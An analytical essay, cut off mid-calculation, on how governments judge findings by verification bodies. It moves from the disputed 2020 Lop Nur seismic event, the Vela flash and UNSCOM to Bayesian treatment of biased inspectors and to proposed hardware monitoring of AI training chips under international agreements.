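| Tunnel-shaped cavity | 5 to 10 times | 30 to 60 tonnes | 50 to 100 tonnes |
| Large cavity in rock | 20 to 40 times | 7.5 to 15 tonnes | 200 to 400 tonnes |
| Cavity in a salt dome | 70 times | About 4 tonnes | 700 tonnes |

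Experts disagree about which row applies. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, think the geology is suitable because the site lies in a salt lake. But Liang writes that China's earlier tests there took place in granite and other rock, and a salt lake is not necessarily a thick dome like the one in the American experiment. The figures for rock are therefore the safer guide.

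A cavity for such a test would not be impossibly large. Kitov estimates that one with a radius of about 20 metres could hide a 1,000-tonne explosion. If the volume needed grows in proportion to the yield, a 300-tonne explosion would need a radius of about 13 metres. He also warns that radioactive gas can leak through cracks in hard rock and reveal a test that seismometers missed. Osugi notes that nobody has announced finding any such gas from June 2020.

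Rombach, an analyst at a Berlin research institute, multiplies an apparent yield of 10 tonnes by 20 to 40 to correct for muffling, and gets a true yield of 200 to 400 tonnes. He argues that this strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because the chemical explosions in permitted weapons experiments are less powerful. The arithmetic is right, but the argument is nearly circular. The yield is only that large if China muffled the explosion, and the public reason for thinking it did is the American claim that the explosion was a secret nuclear test. Without muffling, the signal represents about 10 tonnes, which chemical explosives could easily supply.

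Evidence of a cavity would not show that the explosion was nuclear, either. On 30 September 2026, the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026). It used a tunnel to imitate a decoupled nuclear test (Trevithick, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, 2026). Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that China might have wanted to learn the same thing in 2020, but with a nuclear device.

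### What "not detected" is worth

A muffled explosion of 300 tonnes would fall far below the level at which the CTBTO can identify a nuclear test, so its network would probably report no identifiable test whether or not one had taken place. The empty searches in Iraq had the same problem to a lesser degree. If the network had a 2 per cent chance of identifying a well-muffled test, someone who put the chance of a test at 50 per cent before Floyd's first statement should have lowered it only to 49.5 per cent afterwards.

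Li was therefore wrong to treat the statement as proof of innocence. It was evidence against an unmuffled test of 500 tonnes or more, which DiNanno had not alleged. The American argument has the opposite weakness. Decoupling would explain why a real test left such a faint signal, but small earthquakes and mine blasts also produce faint signals, so the faintness is not evidence of concealment.

How much weight the signal deserves depends on how common such signals are. Kitov, a seismologist, reprocessed the network's data for 21 to 23 June 2020 with a method that searches for waves resembling those of known events nearby. His program listed 30 small events across roughly 580,000 square kilometres around Lop Nur, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 occurred between 6:00 and 15:00 Greenwich time, which suggested to him that most came from open-pit mines and other industry. The tremor Yeaw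 described also occurred during those hours.

If the 30 events had been evenly spread, about one every two days would have fallen within 100 kilometres of the test site. The actual rate there was probably lower, because two busy spots lay near opposite corners of the region. A computer produced the list, so an analyst would also have to review it. Kitov did not have the time of the alleged test, so he did not examine the two signals at 9:18. His study shows that small tremors were common in the region, but not what caused this one.

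The strength of the seismic evidence also depends on how the Americans arrived at the date. If an intercepted message or a human source pointed to a test on 22 June, and analysts then found an explosion-like signal at the right hour, the match would be impressive. If they had searched years of recordings for any such signal near Lop Nur, they would probably have found one even if China had never tested. Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether the government had evidence beyond the seismic readings. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from a Polish research institute, infers high confidence because members of Congress with access to the intelligence have not disputed the allegation. That is weak evidence, because Congress was also slow to challenge the secret estimate on Iraq.

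### Attempts to get more from the evidence

Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of Lop Nur's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They call the result inconclusive. China could have used another part of the very large site, and a test in an existing tunnel might not have left marks on the surface. Other images show new tunnels, roads and drilling since then. This work makes it more plausible that China wants the ability to test, but Rombach points out that similar construction has taken place at the American and Russian sites.

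The pair also searched earthquake catalogues and found nothing at the site that day. The nearest candidate was a magnitude 4.1 event about 200 kilometres away, at 6:38 pm local time. This is evidently the 10:38 Greenwich event that Kitov found in the CTBTO's bulletin. It happened 80 minutes after the alleged test, and he considered it too strong to be mistaken for one.

The 12-second gap has attracted the most interest. An explosion can cause a second tremor when the roof of its cavity falls in, and Rombach writes that "this is precisely what happened". Science reports more cautiously that such pairs can come from a blast and a collapse or simply from earthquakes. Yeaw had spoken of "a singular explosion". In late February the seismologist Steven Gibbons, who had led the study of the 2022 earthquake, began publicly analysing the American trace. He noticed that a signal had arrived from a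 similar direction about ten seconds before the one the US government had labelled. A blast and a collapse would produce signals from a similar direction, but so would two small earthquakes on the same fault. The blog that quoted him said he had not yet published a conclusion.

As of August, Rombach still called the evidence inconclusive, but he argued that if China did not respond openly to the allegations, there would be "strong grounds" for concluding that the event was a secret test. China is secretive about its nuclear forces in general, so its silence would be weak evidence, as Iraq's missing records were. Like Russia, China also declined the Biden administration's invitation to the nuclear powers to send observers to the Nevada test site.

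### Why nobody could inspect

Osugi lists the measures, besides sensors, that the test-ban treaty provides for cases like this one. A state can ask another to clarify a suspicious event, directly or through the organisation, and can request an on-site inspection. Members may also announce large chemical explosions in advance. Osugi thinks such notice might have prevented the suspicion, but the provision covers explosions of 300 tonnes or more, and this signal was equivalent to perhaps 10 tonnes.

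None of this is available until nine more states, including the United States and China, ratify the treaty. By not ratifying it, each of the two has helped block a procedure that could have tested its own claim.

Inspectors might have found something with the instruments *Science* describes, which look for hidden cavities by measuring gravity, electrical resistance or the passage of seismic waves. But the treaty limits an inspection to 1,000 square kilometres and 50 kilometres in any direction, so a single inspection could not have covered both of the CTBTO's positions, let alone the test site as well. Washington also made its accusation after more than five and a half years. By then, two of the most telling gases from a nuclear explosion would have almost entirely decayed, because xenon-133 loses half its radioactivity in about 5 days and argon-37 in about 35.

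The quickest remedy would be for China to release its own seismic records, which does not require the treaty. China's earthquake administration runs a large network of seismometers, and Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told Science that its seismologists "surely have such data sets". Records from a few stations on different sides of Lop Nur could show whether the waves looked alike from every direction, and would give a much better location for the event. China has not released them. PISM adds that the State Department complained in 2020 that China was blocking the CTBTO's access to data from sensors on Chinese territory.

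### China's charge of pretext

China's Foreign Ministry called the accusation a "fabrication of pretexts" for new American tests. The timing gives this claim some support. On 30 October 2025, three months before DiNanno spoke, President Donald Trump announced that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. DiNanno mentioned that announcement immediately before he turned to China. The accusation would also help justify new tests, since Rombach writes that the American moratorium allows testing to resume if another state tests.

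However, officials could have known about the alleged test long before they made it public, and it could have been one of Trump's reasons. Osugi considers the connection unclear. PISM suggests that Washington may instead have wanted to deter China from testing again. Even if China did test in 2020, the accusation could be a pretext, and if the tremor was an earthquake, Yeaw may have sincerely misread it.

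Outsiders could at least check the seismic data. The Makanchi station belongs to the shared international network, so once Yeaw gave the time of the event, NORSAR could examine the same recording and publish its doubts within two days. Any other intelligence the United States has comes from national sources, so outsiders must take it on trust.

### The flash over the South Atlantic, 1979

On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, built to detect nuclear explosions, recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic or the southern Indian Ocean. A nuclear explosion in the air flashes twice because its shock wave briefly hides the fireball. Vela satellites had recorded dozens of these double flashes before, and each had proved to be a real test. South Africa and Israel were suspected of carrying out a test, and both denied involvement.

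President Jimmy Carter's White House convened a panel of scientists under Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 1980 the panel concluded that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion, though it could not rule one out. Its main reason was that the readings of the second flash from the satellite's two light sensors differed in a way not seen in known tests. The panel thought a small meteoroid might have hit the satellite and thrown off debris that reflected sunlight close to the sensors.

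Other parts of the government disagreed. The Naval Research Laboratory found underwater sounds that it thought had come from an explosion near South Africa's Prince Edward Islands, and analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency and Los Alamos also thought a bomb test was the more likely explanation. The radio telescope at Arecibo in Puerto Rico had recorded a ripple in the upper atmosphere that night. But American aircraft searched for radioactive debris and found none. Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had tested a bomb.

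The extra data prolonged the argument because each piece had its own innocent explanation and the panel judged them one at a time. Several weak signals can together make a strong case if they are independent and agree on the time and place, and the case is stronger the less often each signal occurs by chance. Decades later, Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright, the analyst who doubts the Lop Nur evidence, argued that the underwater sounds and traces of radioactive iodine in Australian sheep pointed to a nuclear explosion. Their case has persuaded many specialists, but no government has admitted responsibility.

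Secrecy made the dispute harder to resolve. The US government owned the satellite and much of the other evidence, and kept most of it classified. Concluding that a test had occurred would also have been awkward for Carter, who would have had to confront Israel or South Africa in an election year. Critics have long suspected that the panel reached its conclusion because it was convenient. Without the full data, outsiders could not tell whether the panel had dismissed evidence of a test or had shown ordinary scientific caution.

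### The tremor near Novaya Zemlya, 1997

On 16 August 1997 seismometers recorded an event of about magnitude 3.3 to 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. American analysts had already noticed activity at the site that summer, and US officials soon raised the possibility of a secret test. PISM describes the episode as the CIA mistaking an earthquake for a Russian test.

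In this case, better data settled the main question within three months. Seismologists combined recordings from Scandinavia, Spitsbergen and northern Russia and placed the event under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the test site. A smaller tremor followed about four hours later, as often happens after earthquakes. In November the CIA accepted the view of outside experts that the event was not nuclear and was unrelated to the activity at the site.

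The activity had been real, but it had misled the analysts into thinking a test was likely before they knew where the tremor was. Finding the location did more to correct them than any further analysis of the waves would have, because it showed that the tremor and the activity were separate. University seismologists could also study the recordings, because many of the stations shared their data.

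The CTBTO's estimated positions from 2020 also lie more than a hundred kilometres from the test site at Lop Nur, but they are too uncertain to clear China in the same way. The 1997 tremor moved the ground about four or five times as much, and several stations recorded it clearly from different directions.

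## What makes a technical body credible

Few governments can reanalyse a seismic recording, and fewer still can test soil for sarin or audit an enrichment plant. Most have to judge a finding by whether they trust the people who made it. That trust can rest on four qualities. A technical body is *accurate* if its conclusions are usually right, and *independent* if no government can steer its work or exploit it for other purposes. It is *open* if outsiders can see enough of its evidence and methods to check them. It has *acceptance* if governments treat its conclusions as reliable even when they dislike them.

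A body can have some of these qualities without the others. Before the Gulf War the IAEA was independent and widely trusted, but it missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme. It had affirmed that Iraq had not diverted its declared nuclear material, a finding that New Lines Magazine's *The Disarming of Iraq* says was "widely taken as giving Iraq the all-clear". In 2003 the IAEA was right about Iraq, but the American and British governments went to war anyway. The OPCW's attribution team had strong chemical evidence on Douma, but it did not name its experts, so outsiders cannot check all of its work. UNSCOM, the first inspection commission in Iraq, was effective partly because it was helped by the same governments that compromised its independence.

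### UNSCOM's borrowed staff and intelligence

Governments lent UNSCOM most of its staff and kept paying them. The commission would have struggled without them, because people who can recognise a nuclear weapons programme have usually worked in one. According to New Lines, nearly all the nuclear weapons specialists who inspected Iraq had worked with classified weapons technology. Governments also passed on intelligence. In September 1991, American information led inspectors to documents proving that Iraq had a nuclear weapons programme. When the team refused to hand over the documents, Iraqi guards held the inspectors in a car park for about a week.

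Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who first headed UNSCOM, knew that this help had risks. When American team leaders reported directly to Washington during a 1991 inspection, he objected and stopped it. Later in the decade, he and his Australian successor, Richard Butler, accepted an eavesdropping operation code-named Shake the Tree. It used commercial scanners to pick up Iraqi radio traffic directing the hiding of weapons and documents. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* explains that the United States gave UNSCOM's leaders the intercepted information relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. The rest included information about Saddam Hussein's security services, because the organisations that guarded the weapons programmes also guarded him. Newspapers revealed the operation in January 1999 and reported that it had helped Washington choose targets for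 air strikes in December 1998.

*U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N* (Gellman, 1999), published in the *Washington Post* that March, described a second operation that UNSCOM's leaders did not know about. UNSCOM had cameras at Iraqi factories and laboratories, and inspectors used to drive out to collect the tapes. In 1996 the cameras began sending pictures to Baghdad by radio, through a chain of relay stations. The American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives, and the antennas they hid inside could intercept microwave links between Iraqi commanders and their troops. These links run in a narrow beam from hilltop to hilltop, so aircraft and satellites have difficulty picking them up.

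American officials told Gellman they had considered that they might discredit international arms control, but had thought discovery unlikely. They wanted a source that did not depend on a multinational body. The CIA informed Charles Duelfer, the American deputy head of UNSCOM, but not Ekéus or Butler. UNSCOM's technicians nevertheless detected unexplained radio bursts when American U-2 spy planes flew over. An Iranian agent in Baghdad also reported the signals to Tehran, and British eavesdroppers intercepted his message and asked the Americans about it.

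Gellman's account relies on anonymous officials and classified documents. Ekéus did not believe it, because the relays stood in the open and Iraqi technicians often took them apart. But spokesmen for the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department declined to repeat the government's earlier denials. According to people close to Butler, he said that he and Ekéus had "been played for suckers" if the story was true.

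Nothing in the story suggests that the antennas distorted UNSCOM's findings. One inspector said that the commission had no interest in an Iraqi army corps's "troop rotation policy". So UNSCOM could be right about Iraq's weapons even though Iraq was right that inspections gave cover to spies. But other governments had no way of knowing how far the misuse went.

### The bombing of December 1998

The air strikes came a day after a report by Butler. Iraq had blocked inspections that autumn, then on 14 November promised full cooperation to avert an American and British attack. The Security Council asked UNSCOM and the IAEA whether Iraq was keeping its promise. In the replies attached to *Letter Dated 15 December 1998 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 1998), ElBaradei wrote for the IAEA that Iraq had provided "the necessary level of cooperation", but Butler wrote for UNSCOM that Iraq "did not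 provide the full cooperation it promised".

The IAEA and UNSCOM could both be right, because they had asked Iraq for different things. The IAEA had few questions left and mostly needed access to sites. UNSCOM had requested 12 sets of documents on chemical weapons and missiles, and received 64 pages that did not seem to contain what it was looking for. Iraq had also failed to give inspectors satisfactory access to a headquarters of the ruling Ba'ath Party, and had kept a team out of a building because it was a Friday. Butler acknowledged that most monitoring inspections had gone ahead with Iraq's cooperation, but his conclusion depended on the Council's test, which was "full" cooperation. Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, called the picture "mixed" and gave the Council three options, one of which was to allow Iraq more time.

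The Council had no chance to choose, because the bombing began on 16 December, while it was meeting to discuss the reports. Washington and London had ordered the attack on 13 December in anticipation of a negative report, according to Arms Control Today's *UNSCOM Future Uncertain After Strikes on Iraq*. The Los Angeles Times (1998) reported that they maintained they already had the authorisation they needed. Over 70 hours they struck more than 100 targets, including palaces, air bases, the Republican Guard and an oil refinery. The target list included no suspected chemical or biological weapons factories. The US defence secretary said the planners had avoided some sites to spare civilians.

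The early order and the choice of targets both suggest that the report was a pretext. But the two governments had called off an attack a month earlier when Iraq gave way, so a favourable report might have stopped them again. Most likely, they had decided to attack if the report was bad and felt sure that it would be.

*UNSCOM Era Apparently Ended by American and British Bombardment* (Disarmament Diplomacy, 1998) lists the positions of fourteen Council members that night, nine of whom opposed the strikes. China's ambassador accused Butler, UNSCOM's leader, of having "played a dishonourable role", and news reports alleged that he had coordinated with Washington, which he denied. The incidents in his report were specific enough for others to check, and the IAEA's letter, which was more positive about Iraq, did not contradict them. Even so, the bombing ended his commission's work. Tariq Aziz,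 Iraq's deputy prime minister, said the missiles had "killed UNSCOM", and Iraq did not let inspectors back in for almost four years.

In a 2000 interview quoted in the Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, Ekéus blamed UNSCOM's failure entirely on political problems in the Security Council. The dates partly support him, because Iraq had shut the inspectors out before newspapers revealed either eavesdropping operation. The revelations therefore cannot have ended the inspections, but they made it much harder to argue that UNSCOM should return.

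### The rules given to UNMOVIC

In March 1999 a UN panel recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments (Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*). UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM that December, adopted the idea. Its organisational plan, United Nations (2000), addressed each way governments had gained influence over UNSCOM, though none of the rules fully prevented this.

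| UNSCOM | UNMOVIC's rule | What the rule left open |
|---|---|---|
| Governments lent and paid most of the staff | The UN pays the staff, who may not take instructions from any government | The rarest skills still belonged to people who had worked on secret government programmes |
| Governments supplied intelligence and also took some away | Only the chairman and one office receive intelligence, and none goes back | Governments still chose what to hand over |
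| American operatives installed the camera relays | UNMOVIC's own technical division installs and maintains equipment | Governments could still help to supply the equipment |

The change reduced the inspectors' expertise. By April 2000 about two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left, taking much of their knowledge of Iraq with them. But relying less on national intelligence probably did UNMOVIC little harm. According to New Lines, its chairman, Hans Blix, considered such intelligence the inspectors' least useful source after 1998, because most of it came from defectors who knew little about current programmes and tended to say what they thought the agencies wanted to hear.

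UNMOVIC was better protected from American influence than UNSCOM had been, but its independence did not bring acceptance. The United States and Britain went to war in 2003 while Blix was asking for more time.

### The removal of José Bustani

Staffing rules give less protection if governments can dismiss the person in charge. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, had led the OPCW since 1997, and its members re-elected him by acclamation in May 2000. In early 2002 the United States, which paid 22 per cent of the organisation's budget, decided to remove him. It accused him of mismanaging the finances, damaging staff morale and taking on roles that did not belong to the OPCW.

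In March, an American motion of no confidence in Bustani won 17 votes in the Executive Council, with 5 against and 18 abstentions, but failed because it needed two-thirds of all members. Washington then requested a special session of the Conference, where abstentions did not count. On 22 April the Conference dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The 48 votes were 87 per cent of those cast for or against, but only 49 per cent of the states taking part. *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) cites an OPCW official who said the United States had implicitly threatened to withhold its remaining dues if Bustani stayed.

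Bustani believes the real reason for his removal was Iraq. He told the *New York Times*, in an article the Star-Advertiser ran as *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*, that Iraq had indicated in late 2001 that it might join the chemical weapons treaty. OPCW inspectors would have found no weapons there, he said, which would have undermined the case for an invasion. John Bolton, the American official who told him to resign, says Bustani was incompetent and "made that argument after we invaded".

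Iraq was at least part of the quarrel. Brugger's article, published ten months before the invasion, reports an American complaint that Bustani had volunteered his inspectors for work there. But the list of complaints was long, and a US official told Brugger that the last straw was Bustani's attempt to remove his own deputy. Bustani also exaggerates when he says everybody knew Iraq had no chemical weapons, since Blix, with inspectors in the country, still could not say so a year later.

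Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which ruled for the OPCW inspector Brendan Whelan two decades later. The OPCW argued that the Conference had made a political decision, which the tribunal had no power to review. In *Judgment No. 2232* of 2003, the tribunal held that dismissing an official before the end of his term is an administrative decision, even if the reasons are political. The judges found the stated reasons "extremely vague" and held that Bustani had not been able to defend himself before an impartial body. They reasoned that officials would be vulnerable to political pressure if member states could dismiss a director whenever they liked. They called the independence of international civil servants "an essential guarantee" for the organisations as well as for the staff.

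The judges set the dismissal aside and awarded Bustani the pay he would have earned until May 2005, plus 50,000 euros in moral damages and 5,000 in costs. He had not asked for his job back. They did not decide whether Washington had acted because of Iraq. The OPCW had to pay, not the governments that had voted against him. The ruling is a weak deterrent to a powerful state that wants a director gone, and later directors could see that.

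### Why governments share secrets with inspectors

UNMOVIC's plan assumed that governments would hand over intelligence and get none in return. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson explain why a government might agree to that. Exposing another state's violation can bring a government what they call *incrimination benefits*, such as other countries joining it in pressuring the violator. But exposure can also reveal how the government found out. The violator may then change its codes, move its equipment or arrest the informant, and Carnegie and Carson call the resulting harm *adaptation costs*. A government that faces both these benefits and these costs has a *disclosure dilemma*.

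In 1978 the United States had clear indications that Pakistan was lying about its nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help other countries act, but they kept the information to themselves. The United States did publish its evidence during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, and the director of the CIA later concluded that the disclosures had made it harder for the country to collect intelligence.

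An international body can ease the dilemma if it can keep a secret. Its inspectors can follow up the tip and publish what they find themselves, without revealing the tip. Suppose, for illustration, that exposing a violation is worth 10 to a government, but losing its source would do it 30 in harm, so it will not go public. If a finding by inspectors would be worth 8 and the body has a one-in-five chance of leaking the secret, the government can expect to gain 8 − 30/5 = 2 by confiding in it. If the chance of a leak rises to one in three, the government can expect to lose 2 and will say nothing. A leak such as the one from the OPCW over Douma can therefore deprive a body of future information as well as embarrass it. Blix warned in 2000 that governments would withhold their best information from a body that did not handle it securely, according to International Information Programs, a US State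 Department service.

*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) tested the theory on nuclear weapons programmes. It found that member states shared more intelligence after the IAEA became better able to protect it, and that the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The theory predicts the increase in sharing. The fall in undeclared facilities is harder to attribute to that increase, because states have many other reasons for starting or abandoning a weapons programme.

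A technical body that uses intelligence from governments is less open, since it cannot show the accused state or the public everything it has used. It also depends on the governments that know the most. If they pass on every tip about their enemies and none about their friends, the record can be lopsided even when inspectors check each tip honestly. Some tips may also be deliberately false. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence is risky for both the intelligence agencies and the inspectors, but considers it critical to effective verification. Inspectors can reduce the risks to their credibility by using secret material to decide where to look and basing their conclusions on what they find there. That is why Iran found the IAEA's own uranium samples harder to dismiss than documents from Israel.

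Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations can weaken an agreement, because members learn how many others are cheating and feel more threatened by them. Governments that understand this expose violations selectively, so their silence about a state is weak evidence that it is complying.

### Why a verdict persuades outsiders

Outsiders who cannot check a report can still ask whether its authors would have reached the same conclusion regardless of the facts. Thompson, in *Coercion Through IOs*, uses this idea to explain why powerful states seek the Security Council's approval for wars they could fight without it. He borrows from research on US congressional committees. A committee made up only of a bill's supporters will recommend it whatever its merits, so other legislators learn little from the recommendation. They learn more if the committee's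 members have a wide range of views.

The same applies to a group of close allies, who would probably support the state that wants to use force anyway, whereas the Council includes governments that are wary of it. Thompson thinks the Council's approval informs two audiences. Foreign leaders see that the state has accepted limits on what it will do, which suggests its aims are limited too. Foreign publics, who seldom follow the details, get a quick indication of whether the action is justified. The political scientists Terrence Chapman and Songying Fang have reasoned similarly about voters at home, who may doubt their own leader. In Chapman's version, approval persuades voters most when it comes from a body that is usually reluctant to give it, and a refusal from the same body does the leader little harm.

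An older explanation is that the Council's approval makes an action legitimate, and that people value legitimacy for its own sake. Thompson argues that his theory fits the Gulf War of 1990–91 better. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because both predict more support after the Council agrees.

These theories are about votes by governments, while inspectors are supposed to represent no government. But a technical body can use the same mechanism by choosing experts from countries that disagree, as UNMOVIC did for the Al Samoud 2 missile. Its panel included experts from countries that supported the coming war and countries that opposed it, so neither side could easily blame the unanimous result on the other's bias.

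Survey experiments give the theories some support. Researchers describe a possible military intervention to respondents and tell a random subset that the Security Council has authorised it. On average, the people told this support the intervention more, including those who know little about politics. But these experiments measure the effect of a political body's decision to allow force, not the effect of inspectors' finding of a violation. Respondents may also favour an authorised intervention because it is legal or because they expect other countries to share the burden. To isolate the effect of a finding, an experiment would have to vary the inspectors' conclusion and the Council's vote separately.

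In *Who Watches*, a short study of inspection models for AI oversight, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements. International institutions ran 21 per cent of all the mechanisms, but 9 of the 13 that dealt with challenges, in which one state questions another's compliance. Chennery and colleagues infer that credibility matters most when states are in dispute. They may be right, but 13 mechanisms is a small sample. Two-country agreements also rarely use outside inspectors for anything, so the pattern could simply arise because challenge mechanisms are more common in treaties among many countries.

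### How bias changes what a report means

To see how a body's interests affect its findings, take 1,000 cases in which one state suspects another of a violation, and suppose that 200 of the suspicions are correct. A neutral body accuses 90 per cent of the guilty suspects and 10 per cent of the innocent ones. A body hostile to the suspect accuses 99 per cent of the guilty and 60 per cent of the innocent.

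| | Neutral body | Hostile body |
|---|---|---|
| Accusations that are true | 180 | 198 |
| Accusations that are false | 80 | 480 |
| **Chance of a violation after an accusation** | **69%** | **29%** |
| Clearances of a violator | 20 | 2 |
| Clearances of an innocent state | 720 | 320 |
| **Chance of a violation after a clearance** | **2.7%** | **0.6%** |

The hostile body catches more violators, but it accuses so many innocent states that its accusations are much weaker evidence of a violation. Its clearances are stronger evidence of compliance, because when inspectors who are eager to find a violation report none, there very probably is none.

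The strength of an accusation depends on the ratio between the two accusation rates, which is 90 ÷ 10 = 9 for the neutral body and 99 ÷ 60 = 1.65 for the hostile one. Multiplying starting odds of 1 to 4 (20 per cent) by these ratios gives odds of 9 to 4 after an accusation by the neutral body and 1.65 to 4 after one by the hostile body.

A body that is too lenient has the opposite effect. If it accuses 30 per cent of violators and 1 per cent of innocent states, an accusation raises the chance that a state is a violator to 88 per cent, but a clearance lowers it only to 15 per cent. Condoleezza Rice in effect accused the IAEA of such leniency before the Iraq war.

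Suppose two governments receive the same accusation, and each will vote for sanctions only if it thinks a violation more likely than not. One considers the body neutral, puts the chance of a violation at 69 per cent and votes in favour. The other considers it hostile, puts the chance at 29 per cent and votes against. Neither has reasoned badly, and they could disagree even if both were sure the body was neutral. A government that had thought a violation only 2 per cent likely before the accusation, perhaps because it knew the accused state well, would raise its estimate to about 16 per cent and still vote against.

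Governments that thought UNSCOM was too close to Washington could discount Butler's report in good faith. The revelations of early 1999 later gave them better grounds for doing so.

### Where bad faith begins

If a government discounts a body's accusations because it considers the body biased against it, it should give extra weight to the body's favourable statements, since a concession from a hostile source is unusually good evidence. Iran was therefore not inconsistent when it accused the IAEA of bias and also quoted its statement that there was no credible indication of a current weapons programme. Russia, by contrast, was inconsistent when it demanded a site visit at Khan Shaykhun but not at Umm Hawsh, where investigators blamed Islamic State.

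A government can reasonably lose some trust in a body because of the accusation itself, though this is less obvious. Suppose the government initially thinks the body is equally likely to be neutral or hostile. In the example, the hostile body makes 678 accusations in 1,000 cases and the neutral one makes 260, so an accusation should raise the government's estimate that the body is hostile from 50 to 72 per cent. But the accusation should also raise its estimate of a violation from 20 to 40 per cent, so a government that becomes more suspicious only of the inspectors, and not of the state they accused, is making a mistake.

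Observers should judge a technical body on more than the disputed finding. They can look at who pays the staff, who can dismiss the director, and whether the body has ever reached findings that its most powerful members disliked. The IAEA did so in March 2003, when it concluded that documents describing an Iraqi deal to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. This is evidence against the idea that the agency accuses whoever Washington wants it to.

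The extreme position is that a body would accuse a state whether or not the state was guilty. Anyone who believes this can dismiss every report and leave the estimate at 20 per cent. But the belief is a factual claim about how the body behaves, so the body's record can refute it. For instance, the UN–OPCW inquiry that Russia ended in 2017 had not blamed the Syrian government for every attack it attributed.

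## What an AI hardware alarm would and would not show

Outsiders can judge the IAEA and the OPCW by their long records. An organisation set up to monitor AI chips would start without a record, and much of its evidence would come from instruments rather than site visits. Governments would have to interpret its first alarms with little other information.

### How monitoring would produce an alarm

Developers create an AI model by *training* it, a calculation that can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. Several proposed agreements would cap the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, or require approval for runs above a certain size. States would declare their chips and what they used them for, and an alarm would go off when an observation did not match a declaration. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals. Seven include a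 register of chip locations and seven include on-site inspectors, but only four include monitoring built into the chips and only three involve rerunning declared work.

In the simplest check, inspectors would compare the serial numbers of the hardware in a data centre with those on a declared list. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests that data centres could confidentially report every chip and server, much as nuclear plants itemise their uranium for the IAEA. She rates the idea as hard to carry out for now, because no international body has the power to demand such lists. The first lists would probably have large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. It had identified the sites of only 15 per cent, though it searched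 only for large sites.

Chips can be moved after an inspection, so some proposals would require them to report their location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the delay before the reply limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond is at most about 100 kilometres away. A slow answer proves much less, because a busy network also causes delay.

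Other devices would monitor the chips from outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes network taps, which intercept the data that chips exchange, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large updates, while chips that answer chatbot users can work with far less traffic. Power readings are harder to interpret. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think it would probably be difficult to tell from these readings what the chips were doing if a well-resourced state was trying to hide it.

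A chip, or a secure processor beside it, could also log the chip's work and sign the log. A *digital signature* is a number that a device computes from a record and a secret key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, and changing even one digit of the record makes the check fail.

For a partial rerun, the developer would provide its code, its data and copies of the model saved during training. Inspectors would pick stretches of the training at random, repeat them in a data centre that both sides trust, and compare the results. If a fraction *f* of all the stretches is false, the chance that *k* reruns find at least one false stretch is about 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ. If 5 per cent are false, 60 reruns would find one about 95 per cent of the time. But matching results only show that the developer did the declared work. To show that it did nothing else, inspectors would also have to add up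 the chip-hours and check that too few were left over for a secret run.

| Method | What the alarm would state | A possible innocent cause | A possible violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 200 declared chips are not in the building | A clerk copied the wrong serial numbers | The operator moved them to a secret site |
| Location check | A chip answered too slowly for its declared address | Network congestion | Someone smuggled the chip abroad |
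| Network tap or power sensor | The chips exchanged more data or used more power than the declared work needs | A faulty meter, or permitted work that nobody declared | A hidden training run |
| Signed log | The log stops for 30 days | A software fault | Someone disabled the logging |
| Partial rerun | The result differs from the declared one | The inspectors used a different software version | The developer gave a false account of the training |

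Theft is also possible in almost every case. Burglars can take chips out of a building, and hackers can run a large job on someone else's machines. The instruments would record much the same thing if the operator had done it. They also could not show whether a company acted alone or on its government's orders, so attribution would need other evidence, such as documents or witnesses.

Agreement between the methods could also mislead. If a clerk leaves a building off a declaration, the building's power meters, network taps and chip logs will all show undeclared work. That would be good evidence that the work took place, but not that anyone meant to hide it.

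Much of this equipment does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the hardware methods until researchers make substantial progress, and Scher and Thiergart think most of the approaches they reviewed need years of development.

### An alarm about 2,000 chips

Suppose an alarm reports that 2,000 chips spent 30 days on undeclared work. Each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the agreement forbids any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so the most the chips could have done is

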